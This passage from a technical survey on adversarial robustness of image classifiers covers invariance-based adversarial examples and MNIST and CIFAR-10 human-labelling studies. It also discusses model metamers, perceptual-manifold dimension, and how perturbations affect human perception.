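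Superposition is also consistent with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that real images also use. In the dog and cat example, the best perturbation adds some true evidence of a cat along with misleading evidence of a frog. A new network trained on many such images could learn something correct about cats, along with some false associations. That would fit an accuracy well above chance but well below normal.

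The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a faint texture is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. If superposition is the main cause, giving a network more room for its features while training it on the same photographs should make it harder to attack, whereas this should make little difference if fragile textures are the main cause.

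On artificial data, the extra room removed adversarial examples completely, but those data had no fragile textures. Running the experiment on photographs would require controlling the overlap in every layer without greatly changing the network's accuracy or the features it learns.

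## When is a preserved prediction itself the mistake?

Besides changing predictions too easily, classifiers also sometimes keep a prediction when the true class has changed. If someone alters a picture of a dog until it shows a cat and the classifier still outputs "dog", the preserved prediction is wrong. Researchers measuring robust accuracy would count it as correct, because they carry over the original label and assume that no perturbation within the budget changes the true class.

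Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called such images invariance-based adversarial examples. With f(x) for the prediction and c(x) for the true class, as before, the altered image satisfies

f(x + δ) = f(x), but c(x + δ) ≠ c(x).

The earlier definition put no limit on the size of the perturbation δ, so an attacker who starts with an 8 could replace it with any handwritten 3 that the classifier reads as an 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a limit. They also required that the classifier label the original image correctly and that the altered image still recognisably show one of the classes.

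Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can be an ordinary adversarial example or an invariance-based one, depending on which image the attacker started from. For example, people may see a dog in an image that a classifier labels "cat". If the attacker started from a correctly classified dog, the prediction wrongly flipped from "dog" to "cat". If the attacker started from a correctly classified cat, the prediction wrongly stayed "cat" after the image had changed to show a dog.

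### When a 3 becomes a 5

Tramèr and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which changing only 20 of an image's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. An overly stable classifier still labels the changed image a 3.

The table compares that change with two that leave the digit a 3. Its values hold if every pixel starts as black (0) or white (1) and the 20 pixels switch completely. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change.

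| Change to the 3 | What a person sees | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels switch between black and white | 5 | 20 | √20 ≈ 4.5 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves 0.2 towards grey | 3, slightly faded | 784 | 0.2 × √784 = 5.6 | 0.2 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3, with a speck | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the L2 norm, the 5 is closer to the original than the faded 3. A classifier that outputs "3" for every image within a distance of 5.6 from the original labels the faded digit correctly, but it also labels the 5 as a "3". A classifier whose prediction is stable only up to a distance of 4 can avoid that error but may misclassify the faded digit. The L∞ norm easily separates the 5 from the faded 3, but it places the harmless speck as far from the original as the 5.

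Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that turns image x into an image of another class.

- If a classifier is right about x and its prediction stays the same beyond ε*(x), it must be wrong about the nearest image of another class.
- If its prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only up to ε*(x) or less, it may still be wrong about altered images further away that show the original class.

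The conflict depends on the norm placing some images of the same class further from x than the nearest image of another class. If a distance measure always put the same-class images closer, researchers could set the budget between the two groups and avoid both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure and one labelled example per class, researchers could classify any image by choosing the class of the nearest example.

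The premise clearly holds for photographs in the L2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation of length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. But the argument doesn't show that any particular budget is too large. That depends on whether images change class within it, which only people can judge.

### Checking the digits with people

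Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to find digits that change class within a budget. It searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For the L0 norm, it then copies only the groups of pixels that matter from that image into the original. For the L∞ norm, it moves the original towards that image as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor.

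Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Share that changed the digit, by program | Share that changed the digit, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels on average | 55% | not listed |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

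People rarely disagreed about the unaltered digits, so careless answers alone don't explain the new labels. The difference between 37% and 88% shows that the program missed many possible alterations.

The next table covers only the images for which people's answer changed and shows how often each classifier agreed with the new answer. The two middle rows are for networks trained on PGD images.

| Classifier | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
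|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained at L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained at L2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one in every column. The ordinary network was also far from reliable, and the 0.3 column is probably based on a few dozen images at most. Some images also lie outside the budget a defence was designed for, but the network trained at 0.3 never agreed with people even on images within its own budget.

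A robustness certificate doesn't prevent this mistake. One network has a proof that its accuracy on MNIST is at least 87% under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. People had changed their answer on 37 of those images, so a classifier that never changed its prediction would have scored about the same. On the 50 images altered by hand, the certified network agreed with people 12% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, many of which no longer fit the altered images.

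Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at increasing budgets, and the networks agreed with people less as the budget rose. Even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended network did. The researchers' formal argument doesn't explain this, because a classifier can be stable within 0.1 and still be right at 0.3. Training apparently makes predictions too stable well beyond the distance it targets. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that networks trained to be robust within a norm bound were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

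### Why too much stability doesn't lower test accuracy

These networks do well on ordinary tests even though they ignore real differences between digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. The dataset may therefore contain no images like the altered ones, in which case neither training nor testing would penalise a classifier for ignoring the difference.

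In a simplified version of their mathematical example, each image consists of two numbers. The first is +½ for one class and −½ for the other, and it defines the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but in the tidy training set it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right on this data, and no L∞ change of up to 0.99 can flip its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first number changes the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

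The second number predicts the class in the data, as the non-robust features in the previous section do, but it is too hard to change rather than too easy. Tramèr and colleagues think that MNIST contains such features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one after changes of 0.4, though it is presumably little help in recognizing 8s in general.

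If that is the cause, more varied training images should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Images that only the network recognises

Without a perturbation budget, researchers can ask how different two images can look while a network treats them as the same. Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet network that discards no information, so its input can be recomputed exactly from its output. The class scores are 1,000 of the output numbers, and the rest play no part in the prediction. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the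 first.

This network was about as accurate as VGG-19, a standard design. A gradient-based search also produced such pairs for a ResNet-152, with approximately matching scores, so the failure isn't limited to reversible networks.

Vision scientists have a word for such pairs. *MAME*, a paper on comparing human and machine vision, defines metamers as stimuli that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people recognise a network's metamers:

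1. Choose a photograph and record the network's internal responses to it at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and change it by gradient descent until the network's responses at that stage match the recorded ones.
3. Check that the match is far closer than for random pairs of photographs and that the network predicts the same class for both.
4. Show the result to people and ask which of 16 categories it belongs to.

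A metamer is an image made to produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object in its metamers. People easily recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks, but they did worse with those from later stages and were close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

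Most of these images are not invariance-based adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because they show no class and are far from the original photograph. They do show how much an image can change while a network's prediction stays the same. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too, and the metamers that people recognised tended to be the ones that other networks recognised. Much of what a network is insensitive to therefore seems to be specific to that network.

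Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size had no such effect. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which could be chance, so a more robust network doesn't reliably have more recognisable metamers.

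### How much of image space counts as "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They found that an ordinary network's perceptual manifold for "cat" has nearly as many dimensions as image space itself, which is relevant to both kinds of mistake.

They measured the dimension of their samples, which they made from random noise, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions:

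(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, this equals 10. The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours. It is too low when samples are scarce, so for the networks it is only a lower limit.

| CIFAR-10, average over classes | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
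| Real photographs of a class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |

Both measures fell as robust accuracy rose, but samples from most of the 18 networks looked like noise to people. Only the most robust networks produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which matches images with text. The set of images it matched strongly with a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

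A very large "cat" region passes close to photographs of dogs, so a small change to one of those photographs can flip the prediction from "dog" to "cat". The region also contains huge numbers of images that show no cat. An attacker can start with a photograph of a cat and gradually change it into one of these images, and the classifier will keep predicting "cat" as long as the path stays inside the region.

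Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the first of these mistakes with a toy model. The perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and both its centre and the starting image are random. The average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and each missing direction adds that much. For D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the distance left over when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in the directions it does have.

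With the chosen sizes, the squared distance fell from about 500 for flat ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of at most 1.74. The toy model therefore explains why more dimensions bring a class closer, but not why the class is close enough for an invisible perturbation to reach it.

In the real networks, the measured distance to the manifold also grew as the dimension fell, both from random noise and from photographs. This is still only a correlation, because adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, and nobody has yet changed the dimension alone to see whether that affects robustness. Robustness could also be what lowers the measured dimension. With a robust network, the search has to alter the starting noise more, so less of the noise's variation would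 remain in the samples and their measured dimension would fall.

These results are compatible with the digit experiment, even though more robust networks made more wrongly preserved predictions there, because the two concern different images. Adversarial training widens the zone of constant predictions around each training image, so the zone around a 3 can come to include a nearby 5. It may also shrink the total region that the network confidently labels "3", most of which is far from any real digit. Whether robustness makes wrongly preserved predictions more or less common therefore depends on which images the researchers test.

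### Do people keep their answers?

Whether an attacked image still shows its original class depends on what people see in it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made the perturbations, of up to 32/255, by attacking ten networks at once. For control images, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and general appearance but changes where it falls on the picture.

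The perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to create them, while the same perturbations turned upside down changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions. People also made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the upside-down ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. Given unlimited time, though, people generally still saw the original class.

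Perturbations have a faint effect on people even when they have unlimited time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the named class 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that the attack had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what was in a single picture, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. Such perturbations can bias a forced choice without changing what people think the picture shows.

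*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people can guess the label a machine will give to many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Neither result would show that people mistake an altered image of a dog for something else, because they can guess a machine's label without agreeing with it.

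Whether a perturbation changes people's answers depends more on the attacked network than on viewing time. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made perturbations with L2 lengths of up to 30 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions. They showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. At a length of 30, perturbations from one of the adversarially trained networks changed about 90% of them. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

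Equally long perturbations from the two kinds of network had very different effects, so size alone doesn't decide whether a perturbation changes the true class. But a perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about 20/255, five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that standard tests change what people see.

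Perturbations from ordinary networks may also contain visible content, hidden under noise. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged 2,700 untargeted perturbations of each photograph, made on 270 networks, then inverted and magnified the result. Twelve people who saw only these patterns picked the photograph's true class from 20 options 80.7% of the time. The attacks seem, in part, to faintly erase the object.

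### When the true class doesn't survive the attack

Bartoldson and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network holds the leaderboard record, made the most direct check on a standard benchmark. Their network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled those attacked images, and the three people also rated their confidence. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

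By that rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on 39% of these, or about 280 images, often because the attack had turned the image into a clear example of another class. The others showed nothing recognisable. More than a quarter of the network's recorded errors were on images whose original label no longer fitted. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

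The count of 727 is rough. The three people belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people misread even some of the clean versions, which raises the count. Lucky guesses can make an invalid image look valid, which lowers it.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. This estimate combines a score of about 64% on the 2,629 images that fooled the network with an assumed 100% on the other 7,371, which people were not shown. If the attack changed the true class of some of those 7,371 images, the network's preserved predictions on them were wrong, but the benchmark counted them as correct.

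The assumption that the true class doesn't change therefore seems safe for small perturbations made on ordinary networks, but less safe for larger perturbations and more robust networks. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, while some defences aim to withstand 32/255. At 8/255 the assumption holds for most images, but it fails often enough to limit what we can conclude from a good score. All 727 invalid images are within 8/255 of a test photograph. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy would have to give all of them their original labels, including the 280 or so in which most people saw something else.
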